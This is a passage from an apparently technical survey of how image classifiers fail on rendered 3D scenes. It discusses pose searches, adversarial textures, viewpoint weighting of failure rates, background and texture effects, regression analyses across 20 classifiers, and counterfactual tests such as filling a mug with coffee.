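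They trained several models on these images, then used CMA-ES to search for errors close to scenes that a model had classified correctly. Each search changed either the camera or the lights within the training ranges and stopped at the first error or after 15 rounds. This table shows how often the searches succeeded. The accuracy column is for new random scenes with the training objects, and the camera change is the average distance to the error as a percentage of the permitted range.

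| Model | Accuracy (%) | Error found by changing the camera (%) | Average camera change (%) | Error found by changing the lights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75 | 71 | 1.83 | 42 |
| Anti-aliased network | 82 | 45 | 2.32 | 40 |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80 | 53 | 2.22 | 25 |
| ViT | 58 | 85 | 1.34 | 65 |
| DeiT | 63 | 85 | 1.27 | 51 |
| DeiT, distilled | 64 | 86 | 1.22 | 55 |

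The anti-aliased and shift-invariant networks are designed to keep their predictions stable when an object moves across the image. They did better than ResNet-18, but changing the camera still produced errors from about half of the starting scenes. ViT and the two versions of DeiT, which are transformers (a newer type of network), did worst.

The search's success rate is the share of correctly classified scenes that had an error close enough for the search to reach. For ResNet-18 this was 71%, whereas the model misclassified about 25% of random scenes. Each success rate comes from ten repeats of 20 starting scenes, so its margin of error is roughly five to seven percentage points.

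None of these models was very accurate. ViT got 42% of all scenes wrong, so a search from a correct scene would probably not have to go far to find an error. The size of the change needed is more informative. It averaged 1.83%, which is small, but its effect on the image depends on where the camera started. The camera could be 0.5 to 8 units from the centre of the scene, so its coordinates run from −8 to 8. If the percentage refers to that span, the average move was about 0.3 units, which is slight for a camera eight units away but considerable for one half a unit away.

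Madan and colleagues found the errors throughout the range of camera positions and rotations, with no clear pattern and no obvious concentration in upside-down or unusual views. In Alcorn and colleagues' test, by contrast, the correct answers clustered at certain rotations and short distances. Together, the two studies suggest that both explanations are partly right. Photographers' habits would explain why classifiers trained on photographs do so badly in certain poses, but training evenly on every pose still leaves scattered errors.

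A simpler experiment by the same group shows that higher accuracy alone does not guarantee fewer such errors. They trained small networks to tell apart two sets of random points, each spread evenly inside its own box in a space of 20, 100 or 500 dimensions. The networks classified more than 99% of new points correctly, but unless the training set was extremely large, CMA-ES found an error near almost every correctly classified point. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the amount of training data needed for robustness almost a hundredfold. Adding 20,000 of the errors to a training set of 100,000 points did not change how often the search succeeded. The numbers don't carry over to image classifiers, because the networks were trained on random points and not on pictures of objects.

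### When slopes are worth the trouble

Madan and colleagues also tried a differentiable renderer, and like Alcorn and colleagues they found that it worked poorly. They attribute this to the small number of parameters in their scenes. With ten camera settings, a search without slopes needs few enough renderings to be practical, and it is less likely to go wrong when the model's output changes erratically with the settings. A differentiable renderer becomes more useful when the tester wants to adjust an object's surface point by point. A texture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each has 786,432 numbers, so one step of finite differences would need about 1.6 million renderings, whereas a differentiable renderer can compute all the slopes in one pass.

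The simulators with the most realistic streets, weather and traffic can't compute gradients, which measure how small changes to the scene change the image. CARLA and similar programs run on Unreal Engine, which only computes the images themselves. Researchers who wanted to test a model against a deliberately misleading surface pattern therefore usually designed the pattern outside the simulator and put it on the object afterwards. The simulator's lighting and materials then changed how the pattern looked, and it often no longer fooled the model, which a tester could mistake for robustness.

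*Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) describes UNDREAM, a program that keeps two copies of the scene. Unreal Engine renders the realistic copy, and the vision model makes its prediction from that image. The other copy is in Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer, with the camera and object in matching positions. Mitsuba calculates how changes to the object's surface would affect the prediction, and UNDREAM then updates the surface in Unreal and renders the scene again. Every image the model receives therefore shows the object in Unreal's light and weather.

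The slopes are approximate because Mitsuba can't reproduce some parts of the Unreal scene, such as complex weather. But each new Unreal image shows whether the last change had the intended effect. In a demonstration on the example scenes that come with the software, an object detector's accuracy fell from 100% to 9.5%. Phute and colleagues put no limit on how strange the surface could look, and they note that large drops are common without such a limit.

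UNDREAM optimises an object's surface pattern to confuse a detector, whereas the searches above vary its pose. Cars aren't manufactured with such patterns, so the result shows worst-case robustness to someone tampering with an object and can't be used to estimate how often the detector would fail on ordinary cars.

### What is a failure rate a percentage of?

Alcorn and colleagues write in their abstract that classifiers misclassify 97% of an object's pose space. Yet Inception-v3 correctly classified 83.23% of the 36 ordinary views of the same objects. The same classifier and objects produced error rates of 17% and 97% mainly because the poses were chosen differently, though the backgrounds and lights also differed slightly. The ordinary views showed the objects upright at a distance of 4, 6 or 8 units. The random poses allowed any rotation and distances across a range of 28 units, so at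 most 29% of them were within 8 units.

A failure rate is a weighted average:

F = Σ p_g e_g,

where e_g is the model's error rate on one group of scenes, p_g is the share of scenes in that group, and the sum runs over all the groups. The model determines the error rates, but the tester chooses the shares. This invented example has one classifier, one school bus and three different mixes of viewpoints:

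| Group of views | Error rate (%) | Share with uniform sampling (%) | Share for a street camera (%) | Share for a drone at crash sites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright and fairly close | 15 | 2 | 90 | 20 |
| Upright, but distant or seen steeply from above | 92 | 18 | 9.9 | 60 |
| Tipped over or upside down | 99.5 | 80 | 0.1 | 20 |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **96** | **23** | **78** |

The classifier is the same in every column, and all three totals are correct. But the 96% failure rate would badly mislead someone who installs street cameras.

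There is more than one way to sample viewpoints uniformly. If a tester draws the camera's elevation evenly from all the angles between straight down and straight up, a third of the views will be within 30 degrees of the vertical. If the tester instead spreads the camera positions evenly over a sphere around the object, as Madan and colleagues did, only 13% will be, because the regions near the poles of a sphere are small. A model that does badly on views from above and below will therefore get a worse score with the first method.

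A tester who has saved the parameters of every image can recalculate the failure rate for a different mix of scenes without rendering anything new, by giving more weight to scenes that are common in the new mix. This works poorly if the original sample contains few of those scenes. Out of 5,000 uniform samples in the example, only 100 would show the bus upright and fairly close, and those 100 images would have to represent 90% of the street camera's views. Their error rate alone would be uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. Rendering several thousand more images of ordinary views would be better.

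Testers who want a realistic mix of views rarely know how often a camera will see each one, and photographs from the internet are a poor guide because people choose what to photograph. A realistic average can also hide the cases that matter most. For the street camera, overturned buses add only a tenth of a percentage point to the failure rate, so a model that missed every one would score almost the same as a model that recognised them all. The tester should publish the error rate for each group of views along with the total, so that someone who cares about overturned buses can look up that rate.

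## Which scene changes make image classifiers fail?

Most of the searches above changed an object's pose. A classifier can also fail because of the background, the object's surface appearance, the camera's distance or the colour of the light. Researchers have tested all of these with rendered scenes, but they are hard to rank because a property looks more harmful when the tester varies it more widely. Size barely matters in one study below, while camera distance matters most in another, probably partly because the first study varied the object's apparent size about threefold and the second about eightfold.

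### Busy backgrounds and unfamiliar ones

Leclerc and colleagues first rendered objects from 16 classes in 20 environments, with random positions, orientations and sizes. They used the images to test ResNet-18, which classifies 69.8% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly. Its average accuracy on a grey pier was a fifth of its accuracy in a factory yard. The background also mattered much more for some objects, such as the orange and the lemon, than for others, such as the tennis ball.

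They then put the mug in 408 environments from a website that tags each one by content. The classifier did best in environments with tags such as "skies", "field" and "mountain", and worst in those with "indoor", "city" and "building". One might expect the opposite from a model that uses context as a clue, since people photograph far more mugs in offices than on mountains.

Leclerc and colleagues suspected that background clutter made the classifier fail. They measured clutter by running each background through an edge detection filter, which makes pixels bright where the picture changes sharply and leaves the rest dark, and taking the average brightness. The classifier was less accurate on the mug when this average was higher. Some of its wrong answers also suited the setting. Its second most common answer was "birdhouse" at a pond and "traffic light" on a pavement, although neither object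 was there. Context may therefore still matter, by leading the classifier to guess other objects that belong in the scene.

Clutter is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is a correlation across environments that also differ in other ways. For example, an indoor panorama usually lights the mug from several lamps and windows, while a field lights it from one sky. Clutter also can't explain every failure, because the classifier recognised this mug in only 13.4% of easy views against a plain white background, which has no edges. A tester could check the effect of clutter by keeping one panorama as the light source and blurring only the backdrop in steps. If accuracy rose with the blur, clutter would be the cause, since the light on the mug would not have changed.

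Unlike Leclerc and colleagues, Bordes and colleagues knew which backgrounds were in their classifier's training data, because in *PUG* they trained a ResNet-50 on images of animals they had rendered themselves. They used all 70 animals in 50 of the 64 backgrounds for training and kept the other 14 for testing. The network classified more than 99% of the training images and 80% of the test images correctly. When they trained on 30 backgrounds and tested on the other 34, test accuracy fell much further.

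The network reached 80% accuracy on 70 classes, but the test was easy in most respects. It used the same 3D animals, sizes, textures and camera angles as the training images, and only the places were new. The training images showed each animal in 50 places, yet the network still misclassified about one in five test images. It would presumably do worse on a different 3D elephant from the one used in training.

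Bordes and colleagues also trained the network on images of 10 or 20 of the animals in all 64 backgrounds. This lowered its accuracy on the remaining animals when they appeared in the backgrounds held back from their training images. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the network had seen those backgrounds with only a few animals, so it learned to associate the backgrounds with them. When it saw a penguin in the museum, it would then treat the museum as evidence for the animals it had seen there during training.

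### When two harmless changes fail together

The orange that ResNet-18 missed at double zoom in one sunlit mountain scene is a different kind of background failure, since double zoom was usually harmless. If A(z, b) is the accuracy at zoom z in background b, a tester can split it into four parts:

A(z, b) = a + u_z + v_b + w_zb,

where a is the overall average, u_z is the effect of the zoom, v_b is the effect of the background, and w_zb is the interaction, which is whatever the first three parts leave unexplained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average is 80%, double zoom adds 10 points and the mountain scene takes away 5. Adding these predicts 85%. If the model in fact gets every such image wrong, the interaction is −85 points, far larger than either effect alone.

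The result of a test that changes only one property therefore holds only for the values at which the tester kept the others.

### Objects with the wrong surface

Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that when an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually classified it by texture, while people usually went by shape. Convolutional networks, which include ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, build up their answers from small local filters. The study used style transfer to make its images, so they looked more like paintings than photographs.

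Leclerc and colleagues repeated the test in 3D. They wrapped objects such as a teapot, a hammer and a banana in the skin of a cow, crocodile, elephant, leopard, snake, tiger or zebra. They report using eight objects, which gives 56 combinations, although a footnote names ten. They rendered the objects from many positions in a virtual studio and kept only the views that ResNet-18 classified correctly when the object had its original surface. With the animal skins, accuracy on those views fell from 100% to 5–10%, and the drop was about the same for every skin.

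Some of this fall in accuracy is inevitable because the test kept only images the classifier got right. The classifier had trouble with the bowl and the mug even in easy views, so it may have only barely classified many of those images correctly, and almost any change would have made it fail. A useful control would be to give each object a second ordinary surface, such as a blue glaze for the mug, and measure how much accuracy falls.

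The wrong answers are better evidence that texture was the cause, because the classifier's answers matched the animal skin more often than the object. The pitcher was an exception, because the classifier most often called it a vase whatever its skin. Leclerc and colleagues looked at the training photographs and suggest that the classifier had to learn the shape of vases because their surfaces vary so much. If that is right, varied surfaces in the training data should reduce the problem for other objects too.

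The animal experiments in *PUG* give this idea some support. Each animal appeared with its natural surface or covered in a grass, sky or asphalt texture. When the training set contained every texture for at least ten of the animals, the network did better on the other animals in textures it had not seen on them. The opposite happened with backgrounds. Training on grass alone worked badly because the network came to rely on that texture much more than a network trained on natural surfaces relied on those. This is a little surprising because grass hides an animal's colours, which should make the network rely more on shape.

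### Turning and shrinking the object

Leclerc and colleagues found that ResNet-18's accuracy depended, as expected, on an object's orientation and how much of the frame it filled. Accuracy fell as the researchers turned or tilted most objects, but stayed fairly steady for balls, which look similar from every side. For uneven objects such as the drill, accuracy varied widely with orientation.

Bordes and colleagues found that the size of the animals in the training images affected how well a network recognised animals of other sizes. They used animals at 0.7, 1 and 1.3 times normal size. A network trained on medium animals did well on small and large ones, while one trained only on small animals did worse on the other two sizes. The medium size was within 30% of the other two, whereas the largest animals were almost twice the size of the smallest.

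These experiments show that each property can cause errors, but they don't measure the properties' effects on a common scale. They also used only a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50.

### Nine properties in twenty classifiers

Galella and colleagues used MAPS to compare how nine scene parameters affect 20 classifiers. Fifteen are convolutional networks and five are transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with each other. All 20 were trained on the standard ImageNet photographs. Their accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs ranges from 56.5% for AlexNet to 84.1% for ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network from 2022 and the largest of the three ConvNeXt versions tested.

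To keep the number of renderings manageable, they chose 100 of the 560 classes in MAPS. They sorted the classes into 20 groups by meaning, then took the most central class of each group and its four nearest neighbours. The furniture group, for example, supplied the wardrobe, bookcase, commode, china cabinet and cradle. For every object in these classes they rendered 5,000 scenes, spread over the whole search space by Latin hypercube sampling:

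| Part of the scene | What varied | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance | 1 to 8 units, for an object with a radius of 0.5 |
| Camera | Elevation | From one vertical extreme to the other |
| Camera | Azimuth (position around the object) and roll | Full circle |
| Lamp | Power | 0.1 to 1 |
| Lamp | Elevation and azimuth | Any direction |
| Background | Hue and saturation | Any hue, from grey to full colour |

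For each image, they recorded the decision margin, which is positive when the classifier's answer is correct. They then fitted a regression for each pair of classifier and object to find how well the nine settings predict the margin and which matter most.

The simpler of their two regressions is linear:

ŷ = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

Each x is a scene parameter in standardised form, meaning that they subtracted its average over the 5,000 scenes and divided by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. They standardised the margin in the same way, and ŷ is the regression's prediction of it. The coefficients β are the result of interest. Each angle that goes full circle enters the regression as a cosine and a sine, as in Alcorn and colleagues' search, and its two coefficients combine into one:

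|β| = √(β_cos² + β_sin²).

For such an angle the result has a size but no sign.

### How to read a coefficient

As an invented example, suppose the coefficient for camera distance is −0.4 for one classifier and one mug. When the camera moves back by one standard deviation of distance, the margin falls on average by 0.4 of its own standard deviation. Distances spread evenly from 1 to 8 have a standard deviation of about 2 units. If the margin has a standard deviation of 5, moving the camera back by 2 units lowers the margin by 0.4 × 5 = 2 on average. A mug with a margin of 1.5 at a distance of 3 would then have an expected margin of −0.5 at a distance of 5, which is an error.

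The coefficient also has a second meaning here. In general, standardised coefficients follow from

β = R⁻¹r,

where r lists the correlation of each parameter with the margin and R is the table of correlations among the parameters themselves. Latin hypercube sampling shuffles every parameter separately, so the parameters are almost uncorrelated, R has almost no effect, and β is close to r. A coefficient of −0.4 is therefore roughly a correlation of −0.4, and its square, 0.16, is the share of the margin's variation that distance accounts for in the linear regression. With photographs this shortcut would fail, because distance, height and background vary together.

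The coefficient depends on the chosen range as well as on the classifier. In the example, each unit of distance lowers the mug's margin by 1 point. If the tester had let the camera move only between 1 and 3 units, the classifier would be just as sensitive to distance, but distance would vary much less than the other parameters and its coefficient would shrink from −0.40 to about −0.13. A claim that distance matters more than lighting therefore means that moving the camera from 1 to 8 units away matters more than the lamp changes in the table.

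Standardising the margin also removes information. If one classifier's margin varies between 8 and 10 and another's between −5 and 5, both can have a coefficient of −0.4 for distance, although the first never makes a mistake. The coefficients show what raises or lowers the margin, but readers also need the accuracy to tell whether those changes cause errors.

### Curves, products and views from above

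A straight line describes some effects poorly. Suppose a classifier does well when the camera is level with a chair and badly when the camera is directly above or below it. As the camera moves from below the chair to above it, the margin rises and then falls. A straight line fitted to these margins would be nearly flat, so the linear coefficient would be close to zero even though the camera's elevation causes many errors.

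Galella and colleagues therefore fitted a second regression that adds the square of each parameter and the product of every pair. The square can represent the hill, and the products can represent interactions like the one between zoom and background for the orange. With a cosine and a sine for each of the four full-circle angles, the nine parameters take up 13 columns, and the squares and products bring the total to 104. Many of these columns overlap, which makes ordinary regression unstable, so they used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. It finds the coefficients γ that minimise

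‖y − Zγ‖² + α‖γ‖²,

where y holds the standardised margins, Z holds the 104 columns and α sets the strength of the penalty. They chose α by cross-validation, and tested both kinds of regression on scenes that they had left out of the fit.

Each parameter's score is the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients that involve it. Because absolute values can't cancel each other out, many small coefficients that are mostly noise can add up to a noticeable total. The score is reasonable for finding the dominant parameters but less reliable for ranking the weak ones.

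In the linear regression, camera distance had the strongest average effect, and its coefficient was consistently negative. Camera roll, camera elevation and background saturation also had considerable effects, while the lamp mattered less. In the second regression, elevation had a strong squared term, so the margin drops increasingly fast as the camera nears a view from directly above or below. Distance and elevation were among the top three parameters for all 20 classifiers, regardless of their accuracy on photographs.

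Galella and colleagues attribute this to photographers' habits. People seldom photograph a teapot from eight units away or from directly overhead, so the training photographs contain few such views. That may well explain the elevation result, but they don't rule out a simpler explanation for the distance result. When the camera moves from 2 units to 8, the object covers about a sixteenth as many pixels, which leaves less information for a classifier or a person to identify it. A tester could separate the two explanations by rendering the distant view at a higher resolution and cropping it until the object fills the frame as it did close up. If the classifier still fails, the distant perspective itself is unfamiliar; otherwise, the problem was too few pixels.

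Some classes, such as the football, were easy to recognise from almost anywhere, while others, such as the eel, were difficult for nearly every classifier. None of the 20 classifiers recognised a scarf in any of the 5,000 scenes, even though CMA-ES had earlier found a recognisable view of each scarf. Such views must be so rare that none appeared among 5,000 well-spread scenes.

### Similar accuracy, different weaknesses

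Two classifiers can make the same number of errors for different reasons. ResNet-18 correctly classifies 69.76% of ImageNet's validation photographs and GoogLeNet 69.78%, and they score about the same on the MAPS scenes. But they differ markedly in how much background saturation and lamp power affect them. Galella and colleagues rendered one strawberry 10,000 times, combining 100 background hues with 100 camera positions around it, and the two classifiers were confident in clearly different parts of that grid. Their accuracy on photographs would not help someone choose between them for a camera with changeable lighting.

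To compare all 20 classifiers, Galella and colleagues put each one's coefficients in a table with one row per object and one column per parameter. They measured the distance between two classifiers as the square root of the summed squared differences between their tables, then grouped the classifiers that were close together. AlexNet was far from all the others. The recent convolutional networks, such as ConvNeXt, were grouped with the transformers rather than with the older convolutional networks.

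Their explanation is that ConvNeXt's designers borrowed features from transformers, including the way the network cuts the image into patches at the start. On this view, the details of a design matter more than whether the network is convolutional. That may be right, but the groups also differ in accuracy. All eight ConvNeXt and transformer models score at least 79.7% on ImageNet, while none of the other 12 reaches 78%. The groups may therefore reflect the networks' accuracy as much as their design.

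Training can make a large difference even when the design stays the same. The ResNet-50 in MAPS scores 76.1% on ImageNet's photographs, while the one that Bordes and colleagues tested, which was trained with a newer recipe, scores 81.5%. Running both on the MAPS scenes would be an easy way to find out how much of the grouping comes from training.

The ranking also depends on which parameters MAPS can vary. Texture or an obstacle in front of the object might have ranked above distance if the renderer could have varied them, and the plain backgrounds can't reproduce the effect of clutter on the mug or the birdhouse by the pond. All 20 classifiers trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so a weakness they share could come from those photographs and be absent in models trained on other data.

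### Do CLIP and DINOv2 do better?

Some newer image models learn from far larger collections. CLIP, first released by OpenAI, learned to match hundreds of millions of images from the web with their captions. DINOv2, from Meta, learned from 142 million images without labels or captions. Each turns an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that other programs can use for many tasks. To classify an image with CLIP, a tester compares its embedding with those of sentences such as "This is a photo of a mug" and picks the closest. With DINOv2, a tester usually trains a small classifier on the embeddings.

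*PUG* reports results for both on PUG: ImageNet, the set that changes one property at a time. This table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly for some of the properties. "Turned" means the object stayed upright and rotated about its vertical axis, and "tipped" means it rolled sideways. For CLIP, the figures in brackets are the number of training images.

| Model | ImageNet photographs | Turned | Tipped | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
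|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.0 | 22.9 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.9 | 34.2 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 52.4 | 28.4 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 34.6 | 8.9 |
| BiT | 80.3 | 42.1 | 22.8 | 37.3 | 23.4 | 20.5 | 6.3 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 47.5 | 28.5 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 30.9 | 6.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (400 million) | 62.9 | 41.6 | 20.9 | 40.1 | 34.4 | 24.4 | 5.7 |
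| CLIP ViT-L/14 (400 million) | 72.8 | 51.8 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 4.3 |

The scene changes explain only part of the drop from the first column to the others. The objects also vary a lot in quality, as Bordes and colleagues acknowledge, and the renderings differ from photographs in many ways. They note that another network, ResNet-101, recognised all but three of the 151 classes at least once, and conclude that the other failures probably come from the scene changes. But one success among several hundred images of a class is weak evidence, as it was for the MAPS objects.

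Comparing columns within a row is safer. The turned and tipped images show the same objects in the same plain salt-flat scene, so the turned column is a rough baseline for upright objects. Every model in the table lost between 40% and 50% of that baseline when objects were tipped. ResNet-50 and Swin both lost 40%, although Swin's baseline was much higher, and the larger CLIP model lost 49%. Object size had little effect by comparison, but the largest setting was only about three times the smallest.

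Bordes and colleagues describe their lighting changes as seven light intensities, but the settings they list are white light and six strong colours, such as pure red and pure blue. They also rendered these images in an opera house, while the turned, tipped, size and texture images all use the salt flats. The very low scores in the light column could come from the colours, the opera house or both. They don't contradict the finding that lighting mattered little in MAPS, where the lamp's power and direction changed but its colour didn't.

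Training on larger datasets didn't make CLIP or DINOv2 generally more robust. Swin, trained only on ImageNet, did best in every column except the first and the texture column. Increasing CLIP's training data from 400 million to 2 billion images raised most of the smaller model's scores by a point or two, but lowered nearly all of the larger model's, for example from 33.0% to 30.8% with changed backgrounds.

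CLIP did handle changes to the object's surface texture better than ResNet-50, losing about a fifth of its baseline or less, compared with 29%. When the background changed, the larger CLIP model and DINOv2 each lost over a third, while ResNet-50 lost 22%. These shares are approximate because the baseline includes views from behind, but the same approximation applies to every model.

Bordes and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between accuracy on ImageNet photographs and accuracy on any of the rendered properties. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because their reported values imply that they compared only nine models. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant. The correlation for camera roll was 0.61, so some properties may have a fairly strong link that nine models are too few to confirm.

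### What happens inside the embedding

A separate experiment in *PUG* suggests why backgrounds still matter to these models. Bordes and colleagues took a picture of a penguin in one place and the same penguin in another, and subtracted one embedding from the other. The result is an arrow, v, that points the way the embedding moved. They did the same for other animals and the same two places, then measured how nearly parallel two arrows were with the cosine similarity,

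cos(v_i, v_j) = (v_i · v_j) / (‖v_i‖ ‖v_j‖),

which is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.

Across nine pretrained models, five of them versions of CLIP, the average was 0.78 for a change of background, 0.15 for texture and 0.06 for size. So moving from a village square to a restaurant shifts the embedding in nearly the same direction whether the animal is a penguin or a cat. The models seem to represent the place and the animal largely separately. In principle, a program that uses the embeddings could subtract that direction to ignore the place. But the measure doesn't include the arrows' length, so it can't show how often the shift would change an answer.

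### Newer encoders and the view from above

The most recent results for this kind of model come from a University of Bamberg master's thesis that has not been peer reviewed, *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (Leinberger, 2026). Leinberger rendered three objects from each of 55 ShapeNet categories in Unreal Engine 5, varying the viewpoint (front, back, left, right and top), material, background, light colour and presence of fog. A second set of images shows the same kinds of object in different colours of plastic. No object takes up more than 60% of the frame's height or width, which keeps objects of different shapes at comparable sizes.

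ResNet-50 did far worse on these renderings than on photographs. The drop was much smaller for DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, but they shared the other models' weakness on views from directly above. This agrees with the elevation result in MAPS, and it matters more here because the DINO models learned from much larger and more varied collections than ImageNet. If a shortage of overhead photographs causes the weakness, larger collections have apparently not fixed it.

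Leinberger also compared models before and after fine-tuning (further training) on labelled ImageNet photographs. Fine-tuning often made their embeddings less stable under scene changes and more dependent on the background. The choice of classifier on top of an embedding may therefore affect the result of a robustness test. If a tester fine-tunes DINOv2 and then finds that changing the background causes errors, those errors may come from the fine-tuning. One classifier Leinberger used leaves the embedding model unchanged and gives each new image the label of the most similar labelled images.

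Leinberger also examined how serious the errors were. ImageNet has separate classes for barber chairs, folding chairs and several other kinds of chair, and a model that confuses two of them gets no credit. Leinberger therefore added a broader score that accepts any class in the right ShapeNet category. By this measure, the newer models were more stable than their exact scores suggest. The broader score is probably the relevant one for a robot that needs to avoid chairs.

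### What has improved since 2018?

Inception-v3's 3% accuracy on random poses in 2018 isn't comparable to Swin's 34% on tipped objects in *PUG*, because the objects, distances and rotations differ, and random poses include far stranger views. A fair comparison requires testing older and newer models on the same images.

On the MAPS scenes, the transformers are generally more accurate than old convolutional networks such as AlexNet and VGG-16, and they do well on a wider range of classes. In *PUG*, Swin beats ResNet-50 on every property, often by ten points or more, even when ResNet-50 is trained with the newer recipe.

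Judging by CLIP and ViT-Large in the table, some newer models probably depend less on texture than older ones, but not all do. When the surface changed, Swin lost the same share of its baseline as ResNet-50, and BiT, which trained on 300 million images, lost much more. None of these tests used animal skins, so they don't show whether a newer model would still call a zebra-striped teapot a zebra.

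Tipped objects are still a problem. Swin classifies more of them correctly than ResNet-50 does, but it also scores higher on upright objects, and both models lose about the same share of their accuracy when objects are tipped. Distance and elevation also remain among the main influences on every classifier in MAPS, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt. Unfamiliar backgrounds still cause many errors, and in *PUG*, CLIP and DINOv2 lose a larger share of their accuracy on them than ResNet-50 does.

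## How can changing a scene explain a model's decision?

Knowing where a model fails may be enough to decide where not to use it, but it doesn't explain the failures. If a classifier fails to recognize a mug whenever the camera looks down on it, the cause could be the hidden handle, the squashed outline or something about the inside of the mug. To find out, a tester has to guess which property the classifier's answer depends on, change that property and keep the rest of the scene the same. Leclerc and colleagues tried this with the coffee mug they had placed in 408 environments.

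### A clue on the mug's surface

They rendered the mug in a virtual studio from many viewpoints. From 3DB's record of which point on the mesh each pixel shows, they calculated, for every small region p of the mug's surface,

H(p) = (correct answers with p visible) / (all images with p visible),

and coloured the region by the result, with blue for low accuracy and red for high. The bottom rim was red, so ResNet-18 did well when that rim was in view. It did worse when the inside of the mug was visible.

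This is a correlation. The testers set the camera's position, so the position did affect the answers, but moving the camera changes many things at once. A camera that looks into the mug sees less of its sides and nothing of its underside. The camera's height, which was also one of the main influences in the MAPS regressions, could explain both the low accuracy for the inside and the high accuracy for the bottom rim. More viewpoints wouldn't separate the effect of seeing the inside from the effect of the camera's height, because a camera outside an opaque mug can see the inside only by looking over the rim.

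Leclerc and colleagues noticed that the coffee mugs in ImageNet's photographs usually contain coffee. They suspected that the classifier relied partly on the coffee, which was presumably missing from their mug.

### Filling the mug

They tested this with the control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. They rendered a grid of mixtures, using only viewpoints that showed the inside of the mug. At each viewpoint, the mug, camera, lamps and room stayed the same, so any change in the model's label had to come from the change in liquid. Two such images form a counterfactual pair, meaning they show the same scene with one chosen property changed.

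ResNet-18 gave the same label for every liquid in the mug at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. As water or milk replaced the coffee, the predictions shifted towards "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle".

The liquid therefore affects the classifier's answer in these rendered scenes, which the heatmap could not establish. But the 20.7% depends on how many mixtures the testers tried, because each one is another chance for the label to change. If each mixture had a 10% chance of changing the label at a given viewpoint, independently of the others, the label would stay constant at 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, of the viewpoints after 15 mixtures, even though any single mixture would usually have no effect. The figure also counts changes from one wrong label to another. And because this classifier rarely recognised the mug even in easy views,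 many of its decisions may already have been close.

A more informative measure would be the average change in the decision margin between two particular liquids,

E = (1/V) Σ [m(v, coffee) − m(v, water)],

where m is the margin for "coffee mug", v is a viewpoint, and the sum runs over all V viewpoints. This measure doesn't grow with the number of mixtures, and its sign gives the direction of the effect. The shift from "coffee mug" towards other labels is the closest result that Leclerc and colleagues report, and it points in the direction they predicted.

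The model's low accuracy on views of the inside of a mug is still not fully explained. If missing coffee were the only cause, a full mug seen from above should be as easy to recognise as a mug seen from the side, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

The two tests also don't explain how the classifier came to depend on the liquid. It may have learned to from coffee in the training photographs, but empty mugs in photographs often have dark, shadowed insides too. One could test this by training two copies of a network on rendered images that differ only in what the mugs contain, always coffee for one copy and a random liquid for the other. If only the first copy depended on coffee, the training images would be the cause. The experiment still wouldn't show which parts of the network carry the information about the liquid or how they combine it with the mug's shape.

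### Was it the coffee or the darkness?

Changing a scene may affect more than the tester intended. Replacing milk with coffee makes the opening of the mug much darker and changes the colour of the light that bounces onto the inner wall. Replacing coffee with water reveals the bottom of the mug. Leclerc and colleagues report no test with matched brightness or colour, so the classifier may have responded to a dark oval inside a pale ring rather than to the coffee itself.

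More renderings could separate these possibilities. The tester would use 3DB's record of pixels and mesh points to measure the average brightness of the liquid in each image, then adjust its colour until two images match. These four would cover the most likely alternatives:

| Rendering | What it tests | Result that would count against coffee itself |
|---|---|---|
| A matt disc as dark as coffee, at the same height in the mug | Whether the surface has to look like a liquid | The disc raises the "coffee mug" score as much as coffee does |
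| A blue liquid as dark as coffee | Whether the brown colour matters | The blue liquid works as well as coffee |
| A coffee-brown liquid as bright as milk | Whether brown is enough without the darkness | The liquid works no better than milk |
| The original liquid, with a slightly different glaze on the outside of the mug | Whether any small change alters the label | The label changes as often as it does with a new liquid |

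The most urgent control here is a different glaze, which would also have been useful for the animal skins. If repainting the outside changed the label at most viewpoints, the liquids would have no special importance.

The tester could also pour coffee into a bowl. If the "coffee mug" score rose there too, the model would be using coffee as evidence for a mug regardless of the container.

Suppose the dark disc worked as well as coffee. Filling a mug with coffee would still help the classifier recognise the mug, and that may be all that matters to someone choosing a camera position in a café. But saying that the classifier relies on coffee itself would be wrong, and would lead to wrong predictions about cola or about a white mug with a black glaze inside.

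### How saliency maps differ

Researchers more often explain a decision with a saliency map, which rates how important each pixel of an image is to the model's answer. Some methods calculate these ratings from gradients, which measure how the class score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Others hide parts of the image and record how much the class score falls. Both kinds work on any photograph and need no 3D model.

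A saliency map shows where in an image the classifier's evidence is, but not what that evidence is. If the map for a full mug is brightest over the opening, the classifier might depend on the coffee, the rim, the contrast between them or the oval shape. The map also doesn't show how the classifier would label the mug if it held milk. The heatmap on the mug's surface has a similar limit, although it combines results from many images and a saliency map describes only one. Leclerc and colleagues note that saliency maps can be fragile, and misleading about how a model behaves in general.

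Some methods would have particular trouble with coffee. Integrated Gradients compares the image x with a reference image b and gives pixel i the score

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × the average of ∂z_c/∂x_i along the straight path from b to x,

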